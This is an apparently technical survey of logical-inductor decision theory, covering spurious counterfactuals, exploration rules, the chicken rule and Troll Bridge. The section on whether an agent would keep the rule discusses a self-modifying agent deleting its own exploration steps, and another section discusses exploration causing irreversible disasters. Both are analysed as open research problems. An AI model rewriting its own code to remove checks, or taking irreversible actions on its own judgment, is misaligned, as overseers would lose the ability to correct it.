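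Chen and colleagues prove that a payment rule can make honest reports strictly best only if every option has a positive chance of being chosen. If two experts disagree only about an option that the organiser will certainly reject, a given report would earn either of them the same expected payment, so no rule can make each of them strictly prefer to report their own opinion. Garrabrant's trader has an easier task than a dishonest expert, because it only needs to avoid losing money on the false price, not to profit from it.

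### The older failure in agents that use proofs

The 5-and-10 problem is older than logical inductors. LessWrong's *5-and-10* gives an informal version in which an agent takes five dollars instead of ten. It does so because it reasons that it always takes the larger sum, so if it took the five dollars, five dollars would have to be more than ten.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, makes this precise with an agent that relies on proofs instead of prices. The agent and its environment are programs that can refer to each other's code, and the environment pays out whatever sum the agent takes. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof that taking 5 yields one amount and taking 10 yields a smaller one. If it finds such a proof it takes 5, and otherwise it takes 10. One would expect no such proof to exist. But let S be the sentence "if the agent takes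 5 it gets 5, and if the agent takes 10 it gets 0". Then:

1. Suppose S has a proof. The agent finds it and takes 5.
2. The agent gets 5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take 10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
3. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent's theory can carry out this reasoning itself, and so proves "if S is provable, then S".
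4. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves S.
5. The agent finds the proof of S and takes 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. The result depends partly on how they set up the agent, which takes 5 when its search succeeds and 10 when it fails. An agent that accepted any proof about the payoffs of both actions, and searched short proofs first, would take 10 because the true payoffs are easy to prove. In an environment that provably pays the same but is harder to analyse, proofs of the true payoffs are longer but spurious proofs are hardly any longer, so this agent may find a spurious one first.

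In both versions, a low estimate for taking 10 keeps the agent from taking it, so the agent never gets the result that would show the estimate to be wrong. *Embedded Agency* calls the general problem spurious counterfactuals. The error is harder to correct in the proof-based agent, because the sentence about taking 10 is a theorem, and is true as long as the agent takes 5, so more proofs could not overturn it. The market has no proof that taking 10 is bad. Its low estimate persists only because no bet would make a trader lose money for it, and an inductor with different traders might lead the agent to take 10.

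Being unsure of its situation doesn't necessarily help the proof-based agent either. An agent that is 95 percent sure it faces the 5-and-10 problem can still apply the same spurious reasoning to the case where it does.

### Repairs that leave the agent's choices alone

A proof-based agent can avoid the trap by searching in a different order. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* describes an agent that starts with the best possible outcome and checks, for each action, whether PA proves that the action leads to it. If no action does, the agent moves on to the next-best outcome. In the 5-and-10 problem, it starts with getting ten dollars and immediately finds that taking 10 leads to that outcome.

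The order also protects this agent from spurious proofs about itself. Suppose PA proved that the agent does not take some action a. Then PA would also prove that taking a leads to the best outcome, since a false condition implies anything. The agent would have to take either a, which contradicts what PA proved, or another action that provably leads to the best outcome. So it gets the best outcome that PA can prove follows from some action.

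The protection doesn't extend to advice about other programs. If the same procedure looks for the best action for a program that always outputs "Low", it may recommend "Medium" when "High" is better. PA proves that the program never outputs "Medium", and therefore that "Medium" would lead to the best outcome.

This agent also needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a proof exists. In a comment on Garrabrant's post, cousin_it recalls that an agent with such an oracle can avoid the problem without any rule that forces it to act against its estimates. He suggests that the fault may lie in approximating the ideal agent rather than in the ideal itself. An agent that uses expected utilities can't copy the method directly, because it usually has no proof of what any action leads to.

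In the same discussion, Sam Eisenstat proposes a way to use proofs inside the inductor. The inductor must give probability 1 to everything already proved, and its prices must be consistent under "and", "or" and "not". A builder can ensure both by allowing only prices that average over plausible worlds. Suppose the list of theorems includes "if A_n = 10 then U_n = 1". Every plausible world in which the agent takes 10 then gives it a utility of 1, so "A_n = 10 and U_n is above 0.5" must have the same price as "A_n = 10". Their ratio is 1 however small the two prices become. The same holds for every other threshold below 1, so the value of taking 10 is 1 regardless of any trader's wealth, and the agent takes 10.

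Eisenstat offers this only as an illustration, because logical inductors are meant for problems in which the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience. Suppose instead that taking 10 yields the output of a program that has returned 1 every day so far. The program needs 2^n steps to run on day n, so the agent can't get a proof of today's payoff in time. The inductor can still learn the pattern and price "the program returns 1 today" at 0.98. Suppose it also prices "the agent takes 10" at 0.01 and both together at 0.0001. These prices are consistent with one another, but the probability that the program returns 1 given that the agent takes 10 is only 0.01.

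The wealthy trader can hold the prices there. By the time the program finishes, the deductive process has long since recorded that the agent took 5, and the contracts have lapsed. The inductor's prices for the program are wrong only when they are conditional on an action the agent avoids. This is one reason for a later proposal to replace conditional prices with explicit models of the environment.

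Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* drops the division. ("Garrabrant inductor" is another name for a logical inductor.) Each trader receives a possible action as input and returns orders for the case in which the agent takes it. The algorithm does this for every action, producing a separate list of prices for each. The agent computes its expected utility from each list and takes the action with the highest. To set the next day's prices, the algorithm works out which actions the agent took in the past, keeps only the price lists for those actions in its record, and computes each trader's gains and losses from them.

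This gives the agent a well-defined value even for an action it is certain to avoid. For the actions it does take, the prices also satisfy the criterion against traders who know those actions. But a trader can price a utility of 1 near 0 on the list for taking 10, and as long as the agent takes 5, that list never enters the record and the trader loses no money on it. Benson-Tilsen expects the scheme to suffer from spurious counterfactuals and offers it as a natural baseline.

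### Is a wealthy trader a fair test?

Garrabrant's example proves only that some logical inductors fail. A sensible designer would not put this trader near the front of the list that sets the traders' weights. A commenter, William_S, asked whether a trader with most of the wealth was the underlying problem or whether the rule could fail in other ways.

The trader needs less wealth than the example suggests, because it only has to hold the value of taking 10 below 0.5, rather than near 0, to make the agent take 5. Suppose no proof yet links the action to its payoff, and rival traders buy contracts that pay the agent's utility if it takes 10. At a price of 0.4, a rival risks 40 cents on each contract, and the wealthy trader risks 60 cents on the other side. If the rivals can risk a dollar in total, the wealthy trader needs $1.50 to match them, or 60 percent of the money at stake. It would need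 $99 to hold the price at 0.01 against the same rivals.

Such a trader does no lasting harm when it bets on ordinary sentences. If it had $100 and sold one share a day in true sentences for 40 cents each, it would lose 60 cents every time a proof arrived, and after 166 sales it could not cover another. Garrabrant and colleagues' theorems about prices hold for every logical inductor, including those that begin with rich traders that bet badly, because losses eventually remove such traders' influence. It is reasonable to expect a theorem about choices to hold for every logical inductor too, but the LIDT rule fails this test because nothing removes this trader's influence. The rule can also fail without such a trader. If the early prices happen to undervalue taking 10, the agent may avoid it from the start, and later results may never correct those prices.

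Eisenstat's defence of the test is more cautious. The dynamics of a logical inductor are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often have to assume the worst about its traders. Eisenstat expects problems found this way to correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, though he calls that a difficult question. He expects this partly because he worries that some of the hypotheses Solomonoff induction weighs might contain agents that deliberately distort its predictions. None of this establishes how often an inductor built without such a trader would lead the agent to choose 5.

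William_S also suggested that, before each decision, the designer could add new traders with enough money to keep the price of every action above some minimum, so that the troublesome trader might lose its wealth. Eisenstat replied that this would not work, because the trader's contracts lapse whenever the agent takes 5, whatever probability the market assigned to 10. The trader can lose money only if the agent sometimes takes 10.

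## Forcing the agent to try every action

To make the wealthy trader's bets about 10 come due, Garrabrant considers an agent that takes an action whenever the market is nearly sure that it won't. Choose a small positive number ε, such as 0.01. On day n the agent goes down this list and acts on the first line that applies:

1. If P_n("A_n = 5") < ε, take 5.
2. If P_n("A_n = 10") < ε, take 10.
3. If E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10), take 5.
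4. Otherwise, take 10.

The first two lines are forced exploration, often called ε-exploration, and the last two are the old rule. The prices of the two actions eventually sum to about 1, so when ε is small, the first two lines never both apply once enough days have passed.

### How exploration ruins the wealthy trader

Suppose the wealthy trader still keeps the value of taking 10 near 0, so that line 3 favours 5. The sentence "A_n = 10" is then true exactly when its price is below ε, so it acts like the kind of coin described earlier, with ε as the chance of heads. The price therefore tends to ε, and the agent takes 10 on roughly a fraction ε of days, but the traders can't predict which days.

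In the earlier example, the price of taking 10 was 2 cents, and the trader lost $50 if the agent took 10 and received its full reward. With ε = 0.02, this happens about one day in fifty, so the trader loses an average of $1 a day. A trader that starts with $5,000 loses all its money after a hundred explorations.

The wealthy trader's losses go to traders who bet correctly. If the conditional price of "utility above 0.5" given "the agent takes 10" is q, a trader who buys the conditional contract gains 1 − q at each exploration and breaks even on other days. Explorations never stop, so if q stayed below 1 by a fixed margin, this trader's profit would grow without limit. The wealthy trader could instead try to prevent exploration by buying enough shares in "A_n = 10" to hold their price just above ε. The agent would then take 5, the shares would become worthless, and the wealthy trader would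 lose ε dollars a share every day until its money ran out.

Garrabrant guarantees that the lower density of taking 5 is at most ε. The agent takes 5 on some fraction of the first n days, and the lower density is the lowest value that this fraction keeps returning to as n grows. With ε = 0.01, the fraction keeps returning to about 1 percent or less, but it need not stay there. According to a reply beneath Garrabrant's talk *What Would I Do?* (2020), such an agent might make the same choice on a very long run of days, with no trader able to foresee the run.

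The talk applies the rule to a game in which going left always wins and going right wins half the time. Without exploration, the inductor may price a win at about 0 given that the agent goes left and about one half given that it goes right, so the agent goes right forever. With exploration, the agent eventually goes left with frequency 1 − ε.

Garrabrant also replaces the comparison of expected values with a rule that the agent chooses each action with the probability that it took that action given that it won. If it goes left with probability p, it wins with probability p + (1 − p)/2, so the probability that it went left, given a win, is 2p/(1 + p). This equals p only when p is 0 or 1. Exploration keeps p away from 0, so this agent also ends up going left almost always. Changing how the agent compares actions makes little difference in the long run as long as it explores.

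The exploration has to be unpredictable to the traders. *Predictable Exploration* considers an agent that explores on a schedule the inductor can predict, and points out that the inductor's conditional expectations are no longer guaranteed to be good, because the traders can again predict which action is coming. For example, if the agent took 10 on every hundredth day, the wealthy trader could bet honestly on those days and falsely on all the others, and its false bets would always lapse.

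### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov introduced an older counterpart of this rule, for agents that choose by searching for proofs, to deal with spurious counterfactuals. It is called the chicken rule, after the game of chicken. Before doing anything else, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action. The search always fails if the agent's theory proves only true sentences, because a proof of "the agent does not take 10" would make the agent take 10, and the proved sentence would be false.

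For an agent that can search through all proofs, the chicken rule blocks the argument that led to 5. That argument needed the theory to prove that if the sentence S, "if the agent takes 5 it gets 5, and if it takes 10 it gets 0", has a proof, then the agent takes 5. Under the chicken rule, the theory would also have to prove that the agent doesn't first find a proof that it won't take 10. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including that the agent won't take 10, so to rule out such a proof the theory would have to prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent theory can't do this, so the argument never gets to apply Löb's theorem.

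A comment on *Predictable Exploration* describes both rules as ways of cutting logical links. When the agent's action is confidently forecast, the agent makes the forecast false. It can then treat whatever still varies with its action as an effect of that action.

If the theory is sound, the chicken rule doesn't lower the agent's payoff, because the agent never has to act on it. The exploring agent, however, takes 5 on about one day in a hundred, even after it has learned that 10 is better. When an audience member at the 2020 talk suggested that the agent only pretends it might explore, Garrabrant corrected him. Garrabrant agreed that the exploration rule was "pretty awful", but knew of no better answer to spurious counterfactuals.

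### Exploring less and less

In the 5-and-10 problem, the agent loses 0.5 each time it explores by taking 5. With ε fixed at 0.01, it loses an average of 0.005 a day, and this loss never shrinks. The obvious remedy is to lower ε over time, and *Density Zero Exploration*, a 2017 post describing an idea of Garrabrant's, gives two requirements for doing so. The exploration rates must add up to infinity, so that a trader who keeps betting against a good action loses without limit. They must also tend to zero, so that the agent comes to act optimally.

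An exploration rate of 2^(−n) on day n falls too fast, because the rates add up to 1 and a rich enough trader can afford the losses from every exploration that ever happens. A rate of 1/n meets both requirements, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, though the sum is only about 14 after a million days.

But the wealthy trader can choose to make its false bets only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The agent's exploration rates on these days are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which again add up to 1. If the agent's most important decisions fall on those days, it may get them all wrong while doing well on average.

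A comment beneath *What Would I Do?* shows that the agent may not explore on such days at all. One trader bets that the good action yields nothing, and another keeps the value of the bad action slightly above that. A third buys shares in "the agent takes the good action" to hold their price just above the threshold that would trigger exploration. Each share ends up worthless, so a fixed threshold would ruin the buyer. But here the threshold falls, and buying one share on each day that is a power of 2 costs little more than a dollar in total. The same scheme works against any exploration rate that tends to zero and can be computed quickly, because the traders can restrict themselves to days so sparse that the total cost is finite.

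The solution in *Density Zero Exploration* relies on the fact that traders are efficient programs, and so can single out only sets of days that an efficient program can recognise. The designer gives every infinite set X of this kind a positive weight p(X), with the weights adding up to 1. If day n is the kth member of X, then X contributes p(X)/k to that day's exploration rate, and if day n is not in X, it contributes nothing:

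exploration rate on day n = sum of p(X)/k over all sets X that contain n, where n is the kth member of X.

Over the members of any one set X, the rates add up to at least p(X) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite, so any trader that bets falsely on every day of a set it can recognise will run out of money. The rate on day n still tends to zero, because each set's contribution does and the weights add up to 1.

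The guarantee is extremely weak over any realistic period. If the powers of 2 have a weight of 0.01, the agent must pass about 10^43 of them before their own contribution adds up to one expected exploration.

The 2018 post *A Difficulty With Density Zero Exploration* questions whether the agent in such a scheme explores infinitely often. The natural proof that it does uses a trader that sells shares in "the agent explores today". If the agent explored only finitely often, nearly all these shares would become worthless, and the trader would keep the money. At an exploration rate of 1/n, it would earn 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … dollars, an unbounded sum, which the criterion forbids.

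This proof assumes that the trader soon learns whether the agent explored. Suppose the answer for day n arrives only on day 2^n. If the trader sells a share every day, its possible debt on the unsettled shares grows without limit. If it waits for each answer before selling again, it sells on days 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on. Its total income is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/65,536 + …, which never reaches two dollars. A fixed ε avoids this problem because every sale brings in about ε dollars, however long the trader waits between sales.

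The author later added a note calling the post correct but no longer very relevant. The days only need to include an efficiently recognisable subset in which each answer arrives before the next member. The weighted scheme gives this subset its own share of exploration. If B is the set of days 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on, the exploration rate on its kth member is at least p(B)/k, instead of about 1/65,536 or less from day 65,536 onward. The patient trader's income would then be unlimited, so the agent must explore infinitely often on B, and therefore on any set that contains B.

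### Dividing by a small probability

Exploring less also makes the agent's estimates worse, because a conditional price has the probability of the action in its denominator. Suppose taking 10 is worth 1, taking 5 is worth 0.5, and every price of the form "the agent takes 10 and its utility exceeds x" is too low by 0.0006, or six hundredths of a cent. The agent's estimate of taking 10 then depends on how likely it is to take it:

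| Price of "the agent takes 10" | Estimated value of taking 10 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9988 |
| 0.1 | 0.994 |
| 0.01 | 0.94 |
| 0.001 | 0.4 |

In the last row, the same small error is enough to make the agent prefer 5.

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016) contains a general theorem of this kind for a different sort of estimator. These estimators are efficient programs whose average squared error no other efficient program can reduce by more than a small margin. Dividing the best estimate for "f and L together" by the best estimate for L gives a best estimate of f given L. But the permitted error is also divided by the probability of L, as *Musings on Exploration* points out. The post therefore argues that exploration steps don't fully solve the problem they address, because they keep the probability of an untaken action above zero but leave it small.

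With a fixed ε, the problem goes away in the limit because the errors in the prices shrink and the denominator does not. If ε also shrinks, the problem goes away only if the errors shrink faster than ε. Learning is slow in either case. At ε = 0.01, the traders settle a bet on the neglected action about once every hundred days.

### The same requirement in decision markets

In decision markets, the requirement that every option have a positive chance of being chosen is sufficient as well as necessary. Chen and colleagues prove that if the organiser meets it whatever the forecasts turn out to be, some payment rule makes honesty the only way for an expert to maximise the expected payment for the current forecast. An expert who plans to forecast several times may still gain by misleading the others first.

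The proof also involves dividing by a probability. The organiser takes any payment rule that rewards accuracy in an ordinary prediction market and divides each payment by the probability the manager gave to the chosen option. Suppose the manager hires developer B with probability 0.99 and developer A with probability 0.01. An expert whose correction to the forecast for A would ordinarily earn a dollar gets $100 if the manager hires A and nothing otherwise, so the correction still earns a dollar on average. A correction to the forecast for B that would ordinarily earn a dollar pays about $1.01 if the manager hires B. The expert's expected payment is the same as if the manager could observe both developers at work, so the expert has no reason to influence the hiring.

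Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, compare the organiser to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. Students will neglect any question they know the assistant won't mark, but they will prepare equally for every question if each has some chance of being marked and those less likely to be marked count for proportionately more.

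Keeping experts honest this way has two drawbacks for the organiser. First, if the manager cuts the chance of hiring A to 1 in 10,000, the dollar correction has to pay $10,000 when A is hired, so the largest possible payment grows without limit as the choice approaches certainty. Second, the manager must sometimes hire the developer who looks worse, and Chen and colleagues doubt that experts would believe a manager who promised to do this. They show that an organiser can avoid randomising by asking a single expert to recommend an option and paying according to the result, but the expert then gives no forecasts for the options that the organiser rejects.

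A logical inductor doesn't multiply payments, and its traders needn't be honest. It relies on repetition to take money from those who bet badly. But the reason for randomising is the same in both cases. If an option is certain never to be tried, nobody can penalise a forecaster for a false claim about it.

A 2025 debate about futarchy, Hanson's proposal to choose government policies by conditional market prices, gives a second reason to randomise. In *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw*, Dynomight argues that even perfect conditional probabilities are the wrong guide to policy. If the probability of A given B is 0.9, A is likely when we observe B, but it may not be likely when we make B happen. In his reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson recalls that prices conditional on a random decision avoid this problem. A coin toss is independent of the circumstances that would normally lead a government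 to adopt the policy, so the results that follow reflect the policy itself.

Exploration helps the agent in the same way. Soares and Fallenstein's agent, for example, avoided the best action because taking it would be a sign of cosmic-ray damage. If damage has a probability of one in a million and the agent explores the action 1 percent of the time, then the agent is damaged in only about one in 10,000 of the cases where it takes the action. The other cases show what happens when a working agent takes the action. But they show only what happens when it does so unpredictably, which matters when someone else is trying to predict the agent.

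### Mistakes that the agent cannot undo

*Musings on Exploration* argues that exploration steps are unacceptable for an agent in the real world, where some actions are irreversible. Its examples include launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downwards when close to the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. An agent that explores forever is certain to take such an action eventually.

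Lowering the exploration rate does not help unless the rate falls so low that the rule stops working. Suppose that one action is fatal and that explorations behave like independent coin tosses. With ε fixed at 0.01, the agent has about a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 days and about one chance in 23,000 of surviving 1,000. At a rate of 1/n from the second day on, its chance of surviving to the end of day N is exactly 1/N. At 2^(−n), it has about a 29 percent chance of never exploring. The chance of surviving forever is above zero only if the exploration rates add up to a finite number, but with such rates a wealthy trader can afford to bet against a good action every day. *Density Zero Exploration* acknowledges this conflict and claims optimal behaviour in the limit only for actions with short-term effects.

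Switching exploration off on dangerous days can leave the agent without reliable estimates for the decisions that matter most. If there are infinitely many such days and an efficient program can recognise them, a wealthy trader can recognise them too, and can place misleading bets on exactly those days without ever losing money.

LIDT can't represent this danger in the agent's goal. The agent has a separate utility U_n for each day and tries to make only that day's utility high. A disaster on day 10 that ruins every later day need not lower U_10 at all. For the same reason, the agent gives no weight to what it might learn today for use tomorrow, so it can't choose to explore for the sake of what it would learn.

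*Musings on Exploration* favours something closer to AIXI, an idealised agent that predicts by Solomonoff induction and maximises its total reward up to some horizon. AIXI tries an unfamiliar action when it expects the information to be worth more than the reward it gives up, and avoids actions that it believes to be traps. But AIXI can fall into a version of the 5-and-10 error. The post cites a result by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter in which AIXI starts out assigning high probability to a world that punishes it for ever if it departs from a certain sequence of actions. It follows that sequence and never finds out that it would not have been punished. The post suggests letting a human choose the action whenever the agent suspects a trap, until the agent has learned enough to choose for itself. It also suggests that most imaginary traps will leave evidence elsewhere. For example, we can learn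 from smaller tests that a full nuclear exchange would be dangerous.

A commenter beneath the post thinks this underestimates the problem, since some hypotheses predict well until a critical moment and then mislead, without any earlier evidence that they will. The commenter also argues that whether a situation contains a trap depends on whether we treat the outcome as random or as fixed but unknown. Suppose action A leads to heaven with probability 0.7 and to hell with probability 0.3, while B leads to each with probability 0.5. A is the better choice either way, but if the outcome is fixed but unknown, each action is a trap in some of the possible worlds. On this view, no design can be almost certain to survive all traps, and we can at best ask for an agent that chooses well by our own current beliefs.

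Another defense of exploration is that, in the usual setting, the agent learns mostly from the explorations of similar but simpler agents. An agent with a brain of size 10^1000 can simulate one with a brain of size 10^999 facing the same kind of problem, see what happened when that agent explored, and apply the lesson to a decision it faces only once. Similarly, in Benson-Tilsen's scheme, each agent in a sequence computes what earlier ones did. Any particular agent then has only a small chance of causing a disaster by exploring.

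The post accepts that agents can learn this way but says this doesn't reduce exploration, since the standard rule still requires infinitely many explorations over the whole sequence. The argument for learning from simpler agents is most persuasive when those agents exist only as computations and their mistakes harm nobody. Even then, the current agent follows the same rule, and with ε = 0.01 it has a 1 percent chance of taking the fatal action itself.

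People seem to learn without taking such risks, since we can work out what would happen if we jumped off a cliff. A comment beneath *What Would I Do?* attributes this to an assumption that our world follows simple, stable rules, which lets us extrapolate to actions we never take. A logical inductor can extrapolate too, but the criterion doesn't require it to do so for actions that the agent avoids. An agent that can't rely on that assumption has to accept some failures in order to learn.

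### Would the agent keep the rule?

*Musings on Exploration* also predicts that an agent able to rewrite itself would remove its exploration steps, because by its own estimates they replace the best action with a worse one. If the agent values 5 at 0.5 and 10 at 1, exploring 1 percent of the time lowers its expected utility by 0.005 a day, so deleting the first two lines of its program looks like an improvement. AIXI likewise expects, at any time, to do better by following its own policy than by following that policy with exploration added.

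This is most worrying when the agent's estimates are wrong. If a wealthy trader has convinced the agent that 10 is worth nothing, it expects 0 instead of 0.5 when the rule makes it take 10, so it has about as much reason to delete the rule as an agent whose estimates are correct. Deleting the rule would remove the only thing that could correct its error.

One commenter replies that an agent would keep its exploration steps if they were useful and it could recognise this. This is clearest for the chicken rule. A proof-based agent might see that it couldn't reason about the actions it doesn't take without the rule, and since it never has to act on the rule, it loses nothing by keeping it. The commenter thinks an agent might even rely on the chicken rule in general but decide, for sensible reasons, to set it aside in particular problems where having it leads to worse results.

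This case is harder to make for ε-exploration, which loses utility every time it happens. The benefit is better estimates on later days, which don't matter to an agent that cares only about U_n. An agent with a cumulative goal could count the benefit, but only if its prices already indicated that its estimates might be wrong.

The commenter also warns against carrying conclusions over from one rule to the other. Most of what we know about agents that approve of their own future reasoning comes from proof-based systems, where Löb's theorem sets the limits. The commenter credits Sam Eisenstat with the remark that the theorem fails if "φ is provable" is replaced by "φ has a probability of at least 0.95". It is therefore still an open question whether an agent that uses prices would keep its exploration steps.

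## Testing the agent against proofs about its own reasoning

Forced exploration and the chicken rule both make an agent act against its own forecast of what it will do. Sam Eisenstat found a problem, called Troll Bridge, in which an agent with either rule can prove that a safe action would be disastrous, and so refuses to take it. The name comes from a story that Demski tentatively credits to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen.

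An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. Staying is worth 0 and crossing is worth +10, but if the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. What counts as a bad reason depends on the agent. If the agent acts on proofs in PA, the troll blows up the bridge when PA is inconsistent, because an inconsistent theory proves that every action is a good idea. If the agent explores, the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses in order to explore.

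Eisenstat's original version, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, has no troll. One action gives a utility of 5, and the other gives 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes the second action only if PA proves that taking it gives 10. PA is consistent, so the second action would give 10, yet PA proves that if the agent takes it, the utility is 0.

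To see why, suppose the agent takes the second action and doesn't get 0. Then PA is consistent, and the agent must have found its proof. PA can verify that the agent finds this proof, so PA also proves that the agent takes the action and gets 10. So PA stays consistent when we add our supposition as an axiom. But then PA with this axiom proves its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem forbids for any consistent theory. PA therefore refutes the supposition.

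This agent unsurprisingly takes the 5, because it acts only on proofs and PA can't prove its own consistency. More strangely, PA proves that the other action would pay nothing. An agent that uses probabilities ought to do better, because it can take an action that is probably safe.

### The proof for an agent that uses probabilities

Demski shows in *Troll Bridge* (2019) that such an agent refuses too. Assume for now that the agent is logically omniscient, so that it gives probability 0 to exactly those sentences that PA refutes. It acts on the first of these lines that applies:

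1. If P(the agent crosses) = 0, cross.
2. If P(the agent stays) = 0, stay.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher conditional expected utility, and stay if they are equal.

The first two lines are a version of the chicken rule. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of line 1. As with the earlier chicken rule, this never happens, because PA's theorems are true. If the agent ever crossed, it would do so under line 3 and get +10.

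Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, its utility is −10". PA can carry out the following argument:

1. Suppose PA proves B.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. According to its program, it does so under line 1 or line 3.
3. Under line 3, crossing has a positive probability. But PA proves B, so "the agent crosses and its utility is not −10" has probability 0, and the expected utility of crossing is −10. Staying is worth 0, so line 3 would make the agent stay.
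4. The agent must therefore be crossing under line 1. The troll blows up the bridge, and the utility is −10.
5. So if PA proves B, then crossing does give −10, which means that B is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B.

The agent's probabilities respect this theorem, so it expects −10 from crossing and stays.

The first five steps show only that B is true if PA proves it. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves "if B is provable, then B" also proves B, so PA proves B. The argument gives no independent reason to think the bridge is unsafe. B is true only because the agent never crosses, just as the spurious theorem in the 5-and-10 problem is true only because the agent never takes the 10.

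The chicken rule, which was meant to prevent spurious proofs, blocks them in the 5-and-10 problem because PA can't rule out that the agent is acting under the rule. In Troll Bridge, the same possibility allows the proof to succeed, because the troll makes the outcome −10 whenever the agent crosses under the rule. Demski calls this a catch-22, because dropping the rule would allow the more common spurious proofs again.

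Demski's proof for an agent that acts on proofs applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses, and a commenter pointed out that this is not valid in general. The proof above avoids the problem by dropping both suppositions before step 6, and the same reordering repairs Demski's proof.

### Refusing a loss of one millionth

The proof does not depend on the size of the loss. If the loss from the explosion is 0.000001 instead of 10, step 3 compares −0.000001 with 0, and the agent still stays.

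An agent that weighed the risk would behave very differently. If it thought it had a probability p of crossing for a bad reason, it would value crossing at

10 × (1 − p) − 0.000001 × p,

which is positive unless p is above about 99.99999 percent. The agent in the proof refuses whatever probability it gives to PA being inconsistent, because it is certain that crossing would lead to the explosion.

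Changing how the agent breaks ties doesn't help either. Once we suppose that PA proves B, crossing is worth less than staying, so there is no tie to break and step 3 still holds. But for the agent that acts on proofs, the argument against crossing fails if its program crosses by default when it finds no proof worth acting on. Demski replies that the troll could blow up the bridge in that case too, and that an agent whose sensible behavior depends on its default action is worrying anyway.

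### An agent that learns to cross and then stops

No real agent knows everything that PA proves, but Demski says the argument applies to any agent that respects the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. Repeated experience might still seem to help, since an agent that sometimes crosses could learn that the bridge is safe.

Demski therefore considers an agent that faces the bridge every day and explores with a small probability. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring, or if PA is inconsistent. If PA proved that crossing on a given day yields −10, the agent's estimates would favour staying on that day. The agent would then cross only because of exploration or an inconsistency, and the troll blows up the bridge in both cases. The proof again ends with Löb's theorem.

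The result is more frustrating for LIDT because, according to Demski, an agent that uses a logical inductor and explores may cross successfully for a long time, then find the proof and stop. With ε = 0.01, it would earn about 9.9 a day while it was crossing and lose about 0.1 a day afterwards. After it stops, it crosses only when it explores, and each of those crossings ends in an explosion, so its new experience supports its refusal to cross.

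Demski's 2019 post omits the proof for this case. The closest available is a sketch in his *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), which he based mainly on Eisenstat's ideas and had not checked in detail. The sketch is for an agent that uses an early stage of the inductor to decide how to respond to later stages, but the argument has the same form for LIDT. Let B_n be the sentence "if the agent crosses on day n, the bridge blows up".

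1. Suppose the deductive process has proved B_n in time for the decision on day n.
2. Suppose the agent crosses on day n. Either it is exploring or its prices favour crossing.
3. If n is large enough, the prices respect the proof closely enough to favour staying. The agent must then be exploring, so the bridge blows up.
4. So for large enough n, if the deductive process proves B_n in time, B_n is true.
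5. The agent's own theory can reproduce this reasoning. By Löb's theorem, it proves B_n for large enough n, and the agent stops crossing except when it explores.

Exploration actually helps step 3, because it keeps the agent from dividing by a very small price.

One gap in the sketch is that the logical induction criterion gives no general way to compute when n is large enough. Demski suggests that the inductor could check whether its own prices are sufficiently consistent, but he doesn't work this out. Day n can't come too early, because a sound theory can't prove B_n for any day on which the agent crossed safely, since B_n is false for those days.

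Second, Löb's theorem is about what a theory can ever prove, while step 1 requires a proof by a deadline. A commenter on *Troll Bridge* objected that an agent with limited time might cross because it had not yet seen the proof. Demski replied that a limited theorem prover can have its own version of Löb's theorem, citing work by Andrew Critch. He conceded that this requires extra assumptions, since a limited search may not find the right proof.

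One commenter proposed that the agent stop thinking before it reaches the proof. Demski answered that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its other beliefs are still poor. Letting the agent's thinking time grow slowly would not help either, because it would eventually have enough time to find the proof.

### A wealthy trader who wants to cross

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted the 2017 sketch. He asked what would happen if a trader with 90 percent of the market's initial wealth traded to make the agent cross. If the trader could keep the value of crossing high even after a proof of B_n appeared, step 3 would fail.

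Demski replied that in some inductors a sentence's price jumps to 1 as soon as a proof appears. The wealthy trader would then lose its influence immediately, and step 3 would hold. He expected much the same in inductors whose prices move towards 1 quickly but not immediately, though he agreed that the difference might block the proof and needed checking.

Appel checked this in *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018), using a version in which crossing is worth 1, staying 0.5 and an explosion 0. Appel concluded that an inductor whose prices jump to 1 probably ends up refusing to cross, and that the standard construction apparently can too. The problem is that traders' budgets limit only their losses. Once φ is on the list of theorems, buying φ can't lose money in any plausible world, so the budget doesn't limit the order. Even a poor trader can wait for the proof and then order as many shares as it can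 write down, which is enough to overwhelm the wealthy trader.

This loophole also affects Garrabrant's example of a wealthy trader that keeps an agent taking 5. If a proof that taking 10 pays 1 arrives before the decision, a poor trader can use it to outbid the wealthy one. Appel therefore considers Garrabrant's argument invalid as it stands, and suspects that a suitable order of proofs could make any logical inductor settle on either action. The wealthy trader can more reliably keep the agent taking 5 when the payoff can't be computed before the decision.

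### A looser link between proof and price

Appel changes the budget rule to let the agent cross. Each day, a trader can now trade no more shares than it would have dollars left in the worst plausible world. A new proof therefore no longer lets a poor trader place an enormous order.

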